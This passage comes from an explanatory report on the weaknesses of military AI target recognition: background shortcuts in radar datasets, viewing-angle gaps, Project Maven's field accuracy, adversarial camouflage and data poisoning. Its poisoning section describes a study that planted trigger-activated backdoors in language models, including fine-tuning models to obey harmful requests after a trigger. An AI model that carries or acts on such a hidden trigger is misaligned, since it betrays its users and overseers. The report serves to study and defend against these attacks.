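| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

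On MSTAR, the network still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles correctly from only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground at the edge of the image. Covering the vehicle with a smaller square, which left more of the ground next to it visible, gave 74.9 per cent. The information is therefore spread across the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle, so radar pulses bouncing off the vehicle are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

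ATRNet-STAR had the same weakness. With the vehicle removed, accuracy was 63.3 per cent, about 25 times chance. To test whether the vehicle's position in the picture identified it, Shaya trained a network on only the outline of the mask. It scored 5.2 per cent, so position explains little. The standard ATRNet-STAR test's random split of the images may explain more. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split can put them in both the training set and the test set.

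A high background-only score shows how much information the ground contains, but not how much of it a normally trained network uses, because the background-only network had no vehicle to learn from. The scene-change test gives better evidence of that use. Shaya trained networks on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in factory, urban and woodland scenes. The whole-image network fell from 96.8 per cent on the training scenes to 22.8 per cent on the new ones. The vehicle-only network scored 30.8 per cent on the new scenes and did better than the whole-image network in all three, so including the background reduced accuracy there.

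But the background accounts for only a small part of the loss. Removing it recovered 8 of the 74 percentage points the network had lost, and the vehicle-only network still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. About two-thirds of the square around a typical vehicle remained ground or shadow, and the training data was limited, with 29 of the 40 vehicle types appearing only on sandstone. The experiment does not separate these causes from changes in how the vehicles themselves appear on radar, so an agency that removed every background shortcut could still have a brittle system.

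Shaya then repeated the masking tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, meaning a large network that learns general features from many images before engineers adapt it to a task. Its developers had trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On whole images, it did about as well as ConvNeXt on both standard tests. With the vehicle removed, it scored higher than ConvNeXt, at 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, which suggests that it relied more on the background. This may be because a network learns a lot about the texture of terrain by filling in hidden parts of radar images, but Shaya did not test this.

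In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent on whole images and 26.1 per cent on the vehicle square, worse than ConvNeXt. The benchmark's creators found the opposite order with their own training settings, so the ranking of the two models is unsettled. Radar pretraining did not solve the problem of changing scenes in either set of tests.

The experiments are also limited to one foundation model and one ordinary network design, apart from a small network that showed the same effect on MSTAR. To save computing time, Shaya trained on at most 800 images per vehicle type in the standard ATRNet-STAR test, which is why the whole-image score is below the 96.0 per cent that the benchmark's creators report for a similar network. ATRNet-STAR contains forty types of civilian car, bus and truck, which may be harder to tell apart than a tank and a bulldozer, so the losses may not be the same size for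 military targets.

### Changes in viewing angle and missing reference images

A radar image of a vehicle changes with the depression angle, because the shadow gets longer or shorter and different surfaces reflect the pulses. To measure the effect, Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from every combination of one, two or three of the four angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and tested them on the angles left out. Each network was trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles.

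Accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle. Networks generalised worst to steep views, and none trained at other angles scored above 41.6 per cent at 60 degrees.

Training on more angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. For a test at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent. When half its images came from 15 degrees instead, it scored 63.9 per cent, because it had fewer images from the most useful angle. An agency that can collect only a few hundred images of a vehicle may do best to take them close to the angle from which its aircraft will view it. Shaya did not test whether a wider spread of angles would help if there were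 far more images of each vehicle.

A gap between training and test angles can reduce accuracy much less when the vehicles are few and very different. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained an ordinary network on four MSTAR vehicles (a tank, a scout car, an artillery vehicle and an air-defence vehicle) at 17 degrees and tested it at 30 degrees. It got 96.4 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

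Military image libraries are usually uneven. An army may have images of its own vehicles from every angle but of a new enemy vehicle from only one. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and 10 other types at only one of those angles, then testing it at the angle missing for the 10 types.

Vehicle types with no training images at the test angle were harder to recognise when other types had images at that angle than when no type did. With a 45-degree gap between a type's training images and the test angle, accuracy on that type was 22.4 per cent when no type had images at the test angle, but 9.0 per cent when the other 30 types did. At 30 degrees it fell from 41.0 to 28.7 per cent, and at 15 degrees the difference was small. The network had apparently learned to use the angle as a shortcut, classifying steep pictures as one of the types it had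 been trained on at steep angles. At the 45-degree gap, it classified 89.5 per cent of the images of missing types as one of those 30.

This failure would be hard to notice in use. The same network recognised the 30 well-covered types 69 per cent of the time at that angle, so an operator could reasonably conclude that it worked there. The network would label a new enemy launcher as some familiar vehicle rather than as unknown. Shaya calls such answers confident, but the published results give only the name the network chose, not its confidence level.

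### The Air Force recogniser

Armed forces rarely publish tests of their own target-recognition systems, so most of the field evidence comes from officials' remarks and journalists' interviews. The best-known case is an experimental US Air Force system that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the system first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

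Simpson worried more about the system's confidence than its accuracy, and blamed the training data. An analyst can check answers that a system marks as doubtful, but this one gave no such warning. Similarly, the hypothetical tank detector still reported 98 per cent confidence at its new site.

The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, although people often attribute the failure to the angle. Simpson's account doesn't show how much each change contributed, or give the number of images or the system's accuracy before the changes. Shaya's results make it plausible that the angle alone could greatly reduce accuracy. The similarity between Simpson's 25 per cent and Shaya's 26 per cent at a 45-degree gap is a coincidence, because the two tests used different sensors, targets and numbers of possible answers.

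### Maven's accuracy

Project Maven has the longest public record of any military recognition programme, though almost all of it is second-hand. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about the project, says that Maven's first algorithms went to US special operations forces in Somalia at the end of 2017 and that their detections were wrong more than half the time. But during one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

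The algorithms later became good enough to use in desert conditions but failed elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy there fell to 30 per cent or lower, and that the objects differed as well as the background.

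Further weaknesses appeared in Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. Manson said that the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or tell intact tanks from those whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not assess battle damage. They also failed on objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent before developers retrained the algorithms on new images. Weather, terrain and ordinary battle damage were enough to cause these failures, and an enemy's camouflage and decoys would add to them.

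The most-cited figures come from a Bloomberg report relayed by York (2024) in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent figures but applies them to objects in general, and adds that the human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

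These numbers are less informative than they appear. Neither account reports whether the people and the software examined the same images, how long the people had, or the rate of false alarms. If a system finds 60 of 100 tanks, about 86 per cent of its detections are correct if it wrongly marks 10 other objects, but only about 9 per cent are correct if it wrongly marks 600. The early figure from Somalia describes the share of detections that were wrong, not the share of objects that the software found, so the change from "wrong more than half the time" to 60 per cent does not measure progress.

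Manson said that the project's staff struggled to judge the algorithms, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also argued that comparing the software with people was unfair, because software can search far more territory and then pass what it finds to a person to check. That is a reasonable argument for a search tool, provided that people have time to check the results and also consider what the software missed.

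### What officials have reported since

Public statements since 2024 have mostly been about speed and volume. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco, 2024), reported that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the imagery side of Maven, repeated the comparison in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official said that the time Maven's models take to process images had improved by 80 per cent in a year. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reported that analysts had sorted through 40 per cent more imagery than in the previous year.

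According to Manson, the Maven Smart System went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models. GZERO Media (2026) reported Manson's view that this speed is making it harder for people to check the results. None of these figures measures whether the detections are correct, since an analyst can process 40 per cent more imagery whether or not the detector has become more accurate.

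NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's page on its programmes, credits Maven with "high accuracy" but gives no figure. The agency has also set up a scheme to accredit imagery models against criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that two models had passed, one of them from Maven. Accreditation implies that someone measured the models' accuracy, but the scores do not appear to be public.

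Neither the Pentagon nor NGA seems to have published a current accuracy rate for Maven or for its analysis of military imagery in general. Outsiders can't easily get one, because Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and its budget is classified, as Kraus notes. The closest thing to a recent assessment is Manson's account of ship detection. In 2023 the project began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Even so, Manson said, accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be".

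The 60 per cent figure is the best available but probably out of date. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors tested and updated the Maven software in 90-day cycles. If that pace has continued, the algorithms have gone through about ten rounds of changes since April 2024. They may be much better now, but nobody outside the programme can verify whether they are.

### What experiments and field reports can each establish

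Shaya's controlled experiment kept the vehicles, scenes and training method the same and changed only what was visible, so the 8-point gain in new scenes must come from removing the ground. The decline in the Philippines can't be attributed to a single cause in the same way, because the objects changed as well as the background, which went from yellow to green, and perhaps the light, altitude and cameras did too. A system that relied on the background would decline like this, but so would one that used the right features and had never been trained on those objects.

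Maven's developers could check their desert footage for shortcuts by blacking out the vehicles, retraining the algorithm and measuring how well it still identifies them. A high score would show that the footage contains a shortcut. They could run this test before the system is sent to another country, without images from there or knowledge of the enemy. Shaya estimates that the two masking controls require two extra training runs for each setting.

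Field reports reveal conditions that laboratory researchers had not thought to include. Neither MSTAR nor ATRNet-STAR tests whether a network can recognise a tank without its turret. Manson also described cameras on small boats, where sea spray on a single lens can interrupt tracking. A boat with several lenses copes better, and a benchmark of clean images would not have revealed that part of the solution lies in the boat's design rather than its software.

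The laboratory task is also easier than the military one. Every image in MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR contains exactly one vehicle, and the network only has to name it. A surveillance system must first find the vehicle in a large area that is mostly empty. Because targets are rare, false alarms on empty ground can outnumber correct detections, and these benchmarks do not measure such false alarms. A network with 99 per cent accuracy on MSTAR could still overwhelm an analyst by marking rocks and sheds as targets.

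Officials and sources decide which field episodes to describe, and dramatic collapses make better stories than successes. Secrecy can also hide failures. The field reports are therefore good evidence that collapses happen under real conditions but poor evidence of how often. The percentages from radar experiments cannot serve as estimates of Maven's losses in accuracy, because Maven began with drone video and much of its material is ordinary photographs.

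### Removing or varying the background

The most direct remedy for a background shortcut is segmentation, which isolates the vehicle from the rest of the image. On MSTAR, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.1 per cent for whole images to 98.5 per cent. In new scenes, it raised accuracy by 8 points for ConvNeXt and 9 for SARATR-X. Shaya notes that the vehicle-only result of 30.8 per cent is close to the best published score on that test for similar images, 33.6 per cent, and required no change to the network.

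Segmentation depends on finding the vehicle first. ATRNet-STAR supplies a box around each vehicle, but a system in the field would have to draw its own and would make mistakes. Dong and colleagues point out that segmentation can also remove details of the target. A tight cut also removes the vehicle's shadow, which carries real information about its height and shape. In one MSTAR experiment that Shaya cites, a network identified 77.0 per cent of the vehicles from their shadows alone.

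Engineers can instead keep the background but paste each vehicle onto many kinds of ground during training, so that the ground no longer predicts the vehicle. Geng and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarises, showed why this might be needed when they swapped the backgrounds of MSTAR test images and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent. Pasting is less realistic in radar images than in photographs, because a vehicle cut from a grass field lacks the echoes it would have produced on concrete. Shaya proposes comparing several such methods under a real change of scene but has not yet done so.

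Simpler variation can also help. Belloni and colleagues used a second set of radar images, showing three scale-model vehicles in a laboratory, with different backgrounds for training and testing. Shifting the training images and adding artificial noise raised accuracy from 78.5 to 92.5 per cent. On MSTAR, shifting alone raised it by less than three percentage points. The larger gain suggests that variation matters more when conditions change. However, the models' turret positions and viewing angles also differed between training and testing, so the change of background may not explain all of the larger gain.

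### Changing what training rewards

Other methods change the training rather than the images. Dong and colleagues added a second network that assigns a weight to each feature the first network extracts. The weights are meant to strengthen features that belong to the vehicle and weaken those that belong to the ground. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty for errors made with the reweighted features. They call this penalty a causal regulariser because they derived it from a model of cause and effect in which the background interferes with recognition.

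Adding the penalty raised accuracy on the standard MSTAR test by between 0.9 and 5.8 points, depending on the network. For VGG16, an older image classifier, accuracy also rose from 96.4 to 98.4 per cent at the steeper angle of 30 degrees, and from 90.9 to 94.0 per cent on versions of the T-72 tank that were not in the training set. One of these versions gained 7.5 points, but another, already the hardest to recognise, gained only 0.5. The penalty's strength needed careful tuning because poor settings reduced accuracy.

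These gains do not show that the method removes the background shortcut. On the standard MSTAR test, the ground helps identify the vehicle, so a network could raise its score by making better use of the ground. A test with swapped backgrounds or new scenes would be stronger evidence, but Dong and colleagues did not report one. Their starting point is also open to question, because they found that accuracy fell as more background became visible, whereas Shaya's more modern network did slightly better on whole MSTAR images than on the vehicle square.

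Training for the worst-off group takes a different approach. It sorts the examples into groups and, instead of the average loss, lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over all models f, the largest value of (average loss of f in group g)

The training pictures for the tank detector described earlier fall into four groups: tanks on grass, tanks on roads, lorries on grass and lorries on roads. A detector that relies on the background classifies about 98 per cent of all the pictures correctly but gets every tank on a road wrong. One that relies on shape classifies about 90 per cent of each group correctly. Ordinary training selects for the background detector because its overall accuracy is higher, while worst-group training selects for the shape detector because its lowest accuracy on any group is higher.

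The method needs labelled backgrounds and at least some pictures in every group. If an army has never photographed an enemy launcher on a road, that group is empty, and changing the loss cannot supply the missing pictures. Giving heavy weight to a group of five pictures can also lead the network to memorise them. None of the radar experiments described here tried the method, so they don't show whether it improves target recognition.

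### Synthetic images and retraining in theatre

Developers who lack real radar images of a vehicle can simulate them, using a computer model of the vehicle to calculate how its surfaces would reflect radar from any angle. Simulated images could fill library gaps like those that caused Shaya's networks to misidentify a vehicle. The Air Force Research Laboratory has released SAMPLE, a set of synthetic images that match real MSTAR images vehicle by vehicle. Networks trained only on simulated radar images did poorly on real ones at first, but some have exceeded 90 per cent accuracy with SAMPLE's more faithful simulations.

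That result came from favourable conditions, since the laboratory had the real vehicles and could match the simulations to them. For an enemy system known only from a few photographs, designers would have to guess at its materials and hidden surfaces. Simulated images may also introduce a shortcut. If all the images of one vehicle are simulated and those of the other vehicles are real, a network can recognise that vehicle by the simulator's artefacts. Shaya recommends separate controls for the difference between simulated and real images.

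Retraining on images from the actual theatre has the clearest field record of any remedy, but also the least precise. In Ukraine, the US military redirected satellites, collected images of Russian tanks and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Detection scores that had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent began to recover, though Manson gave no figure for how far. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently using Maven to help it pass locations of possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed on 267. Probasco describes a smaller case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

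Labelling training images is slow and expensive. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services as labellers, but their work was inconsistent, and some grew so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the imagery. NGA now has a contract worth $700 million for labelling alone. Retraining also cannot help in the first days of a war, when the system encounters new conditions and no pictures of them exist yet. Manson regards that delay as critical because the promise of speed is the reason for using the software.

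During that early period, an agency can at least limit what it uses the system for. A radar operator always knows the angle at which an image was taken. Shaya suggests that software compare this angle with that of the nearest reference image for each candidate vehicle, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The rule requires no retraining or better network. It would not catch changes in terrain, weather or damage, and it depends on an analyst having enough time to examine the image independently.

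## Experiments in which an opponent exploits the weakness

### Whoever controls the cue controls the output

An enemy can deliberately cause the failures described so far, which mostly happened by accident when the terrain, weather or viewing angle changed. For example, the tank detector that relies on background mistakes anything on grass for a tank. A crew that knows this can hide a tank by parking it on a road, or create a decoy by parking a lorry on grass, without breaking into a computer.

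Deliberate changes can also do more harm than natural ones. At the new site, the detector was still right 10 per cent of the time, because some vehicles happened to stand on the background it expected. An opponent who chooses the background for every vehicle can reduce the detector's accuracy to zero.

### Predictive but fragile features

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, often by changes too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such examples can come from patterns that really do predict the right answer. Many researchers had earlier treated them as quirks of the model, caused for instance by too little training data.

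Suppose the label y is +1 for a tank and −1 for a lorry, and a feature f(x) is a number calculated from the picture x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is above zero on average. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an opponent has made the most damaging small change to every picture. A feature can be useful without being robust, and a model trained in the ordinary way will use it because it lowers the error. Unlike the grass behind the tanks, such a feature may keep working in every new place until someone interferes with it.

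To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly, so that an ordinary network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs simply looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the originals and 10 per cent for guessing. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

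In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so a network that relied on the visible objects would have mislabelled the normal test pictures. The new network still labelled 43.7 per cent of them correctly. The theory also explains why an alteration designed to fool one model often fools another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained several copies of a network from different random seeds and checked whether a picture that fooled one copy also affected the others. Some pictures fooled only the copy they were made for, so they exploited a blind spot in that copy rather than a pattern in the data. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network classified about 86 per cent of these pictures correctly,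 whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can shift one by making small changes to many others that overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis add that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

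### What an opponent needs to know

These findings imply that an attacker needs a particular copy of a model to exploit that copy's blind spots, but can practise on a substitute model to exploit patterns in the data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concluded that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected military system, but warned that attacks developed on a more accessible model may transfer. According to AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute have demonstrated such transfer many times.

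Drones that carry their models into enemy territory weaken the protection further. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that specialists examined the wreckage of a Russian drone with an experimental targeting system after it killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. If a computer module recovered from a drone is not encrypted, the other side may be able to copy the model and test disguises against it at leisure.

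### Patterns on clothing and vehicles

Digital experiments often produce large effects. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute designed patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage and applied them to the clothes of computer-generated people. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many people a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The detector scored 0.70 with random patterns in one set of dark colours and 0.26 with the designed pattern in the same colours. The designed patterns also reduced scores by between 0.18 and 0.51 on average for related detectors that the researchers had not used in the design process.

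The effect depended heavily on the conditions. When the researchers pasted each pattern as a patch onto people in ordinary photographs, instead of covering their clothes with it, the score fell by only 0.02 to 0.06. Repainting a pattern in different camouflage colours removed most of its effect, which suggests that fading, mud or evening light might do the same. The researchers did not make any real clothing.

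Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, examined the physical limits on transferring an adversarial decal from a computer to a real vehicle. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, a vehicle's roof has only a small flat area, and a camera high above loses fine detail. In the study, each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across.

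The researchers compared each decal with a control of the same size, because sticking anything on a roof can confuse a detector. The controls accounted for most of the apparent success against object detectors. The success attributable to the designed pattern itself never exceeded 2.6 per cent against any of the four detectors, even in simulation. The pattern did better against some models that label every pixel of an image. A trial with printed decals found no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate predicted in simulation. It could rule out only rates above 13.3 per cent.

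Earlier field results, which Shrestha and colleagues summarise, are mixed. Du and colleagues put patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack worked on an overhead detector. Hartnett and colleagues found such attacks much harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested, and Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches lost their effect as the camera moved further away.

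Many "physical" tests also use scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used printed models 18 centimetres long. In one of its tests the detector missed the camouflaged vehicles, but there were too few images to calculate a reliable score. Both papers used real printed objects and real cameras, and the first varied the viewing angle and distance. But a model car is a weak substitute for a full-size vehicle seen from the air.

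### Tyres, stripes and nets in Ukraine

Armies have also tried cruder methods on full-size equipment. In 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes this case and a newer one, in which Russian crews painted supply trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls.

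The paint may work by disrupting a shortcut that recognition models use to identify targets. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained that these models learn to associate markings and colours, as well as shape, with a type of target, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* notes that Russian vehicles often share the same colour schemes. Todd Humphreys said in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck unlike the images the model was trained on. He expects any one design to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks.

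Nobody has published evidence that the stripes protect trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* reports that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express doubts it, because machine vision does not judge distance and movement in the way that the original naval dazzle paint exploited. That objection is weak if the aim is to make a truck look unfamiliar. Newdick raises more serious objections: the paint may not affect infrared cameras, a human operator will find a striped truck easier to see, and developers could train a drone to look for stripes, since no other vehicle on the battlefield has them.

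Ordinary camouflage may be a bigger obstacle. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. In the same interview, which Air Force Times also carried, he said that it works well in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, and it doesn't separate targets that the software failed to recognise from those that no camera could see under a net, some of which a human pilot would also miss.

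Camouflage also matters less when a person has already found the target. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes attack drones, describes one whose software takes control for the last 500 metres. By contrast, Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that Ukraine's Hornet drones, trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, search a distant area for targets themselves. A disguise that defeats the search could therefore protect a truck from a Hornet but not from a drone that a pilot has already steered towards it.

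### Planting a correlation in the training data

An opponent who can alter the training data can create a shortcut instead of finding an existing one, a technique called data poisoning. Suppose someone secretly adds to an army's archive a set of tank pictures that all have a small yellow triangle on the hull and the label "lorry". A detector trained on them can learn that the triangle means a lorry. It will still pass a routine test, because no test picture contains a triangle, and the enemy can later paint triangles on its tanks. Engineers call the hidden rule a backdoor and the triangle its trigger.

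In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, as researchers had assumed. Such a requirement would make large models hard to attack. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

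With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of that data, a share assumed in earlier work, they would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

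The result fits the earlier point that more data weakens a shortcut only if it contradicts the shortcut. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no counterexamples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

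The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. It also did not compare defences or test complicated behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging a task only in certain circumstances. Gibberish is simple to learn and easy to notice. A backdoor that made a model slightly understate one country's troop numbers would be more useful to an enemy, but the study does not show how many documents that would take. The models were also small by current standards, and none was an image detector.

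The National Academies warn that an enemy can use camouflage and concealment to influence what a model learns when engineers retrain it on battlefield images. Retraining in theatre, which helped Maven recover in Ukraine, therefore gives the enemy a chance to stage some of the training data.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against altered inputs. During training, a program looks for the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture, and the model learns from the altered version:

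minimise, over all models f, the average of [the largest loss(f(x + δ), y) over permitted changes δ]

Adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile features, and so discards information. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) showed this in a toy network that had to reproduce 100 signals, 30 strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak signals, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The strong signals were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so real data is unlikely to divide this neatly.

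Relying on shape instead of background makes the tank detector 8 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the switch improves overall accuracy only if an opponent creates a misleading background in more than about 8 per cent of cases. An agency that expects less interference might still accept the loss if the enemy would disguise its most important vehicles.

Real systems don't have such figures. The National Academies found that performance often falls as robustness rises, and that researchers do not understand this trade-off even on benchmarks. The loss is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe tasks for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model exists, but ordinary training does not find it.

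Adversarial training also protects only against the changes that engineers anticipate. Crawford and colleagues found that it protected well against the blind spots of individual copies but broke down once an attacker could make changes large enough to alter the predictive features. On small photographs, that took changes of about 13 per cent of the brightness range per pixel. A battlefield disguise does not have to be invisible, so its changes can be much larger, as with tyres on a wing or stripes on a truck.

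Combining sensors forces an enemy to deceive all of them only if the system raises an alarm when any one detects a target. That rule also produces more false alarms. Two sensors that each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of empty scenes will together flag nearly 0.2 per cent if their errors are independent. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most of those false alarms but lets an enemy hide by fooling just one. Clothing can deceive infrared detectors too, according to work by Zhu and colleagues cited in the Fraunhofer paper.

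An agency can guard against poisoning by recording where each training example came from, restricting who can change the data and keeping the training archive separate from operational networks. The National Academies recommend such controls but note that separation makes it harder to update models quickly with new battlefield data. Testing cannot replace these controls, because nobody can try every possible trigger. The Academies also recommend monitors that track a system's performance in use, and ask the Air Force to fund research on how much accuracy systems lose under operational conditions when they are made more robust. Robustness was already part of the Pentagon research office's programme on trusted AI.

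### Whether simpler attacks make this irrelevant

An enemy may have easier options than exploiting a model's weaknesses. Jamming a drone's radio link or hiding a truck under a net requires no knowledge of machine learning. The National Academies say that ordinary software and network attacks frequently pose a greater threat than attacks on machine learning. There are also few publicly documented attacks on deployed machine-learning systems. The tyres and stripes are the clearest cases, but no measurements of their effect are available.

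The shortage of cases is weak evidence that these systems are safe. Few forces have relied on them for long, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine's use of AI as still partial. A successful disguise also leaves little trace, because the drone flies past. And armies want to use such systems in enemy-controlled areas, where, as AFCEA's article points out, the enemy has the time and ability to prepare a deception.

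Jamming also gives armies a reason to adopt learned systems. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* cites electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for putting recognition software on board drones, so that they can keep operating after losing contact with their operators. As more drones find targets without a radio link, jamming becomes less effective and opponents have more to gain from deceiving the camera.

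The sceptic's argument is strongest against elaborate printed patterns, which have performed poorly outside the laboratory. The underlying weakness can still matter, because nets, tyres and paint exploit it too and are easy to change. A crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon, while developers may need thousands of new pictures to retrain a detector. Moore has warned that programmers could spend enormous effort on each new disguise for little gain. For a buyer with a limited test budget, trying a detector on vehicles under nets and fresh paint is therefore a better first step than commissioning an optimised pattern.

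## Tests of language models in military scenarios

### From narrow recognisers to general models

A target recogniser does one job, such as identifying the vehicle in a radar image, whereas a large language model will attempt almost any task a user can describe. Many current models also accept images. An officer can use the same chatbot to summarise reports and compare plans of attack, even if nobody has tested it on either task.

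Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, then train it further on examples of good answers. To write a reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore produce different answers. An analyst can see when a vehicle detector has drawn a box around a rock, but errors in a language model's summary are harder to spot because the prose is equally fluent whether or not its content is true.

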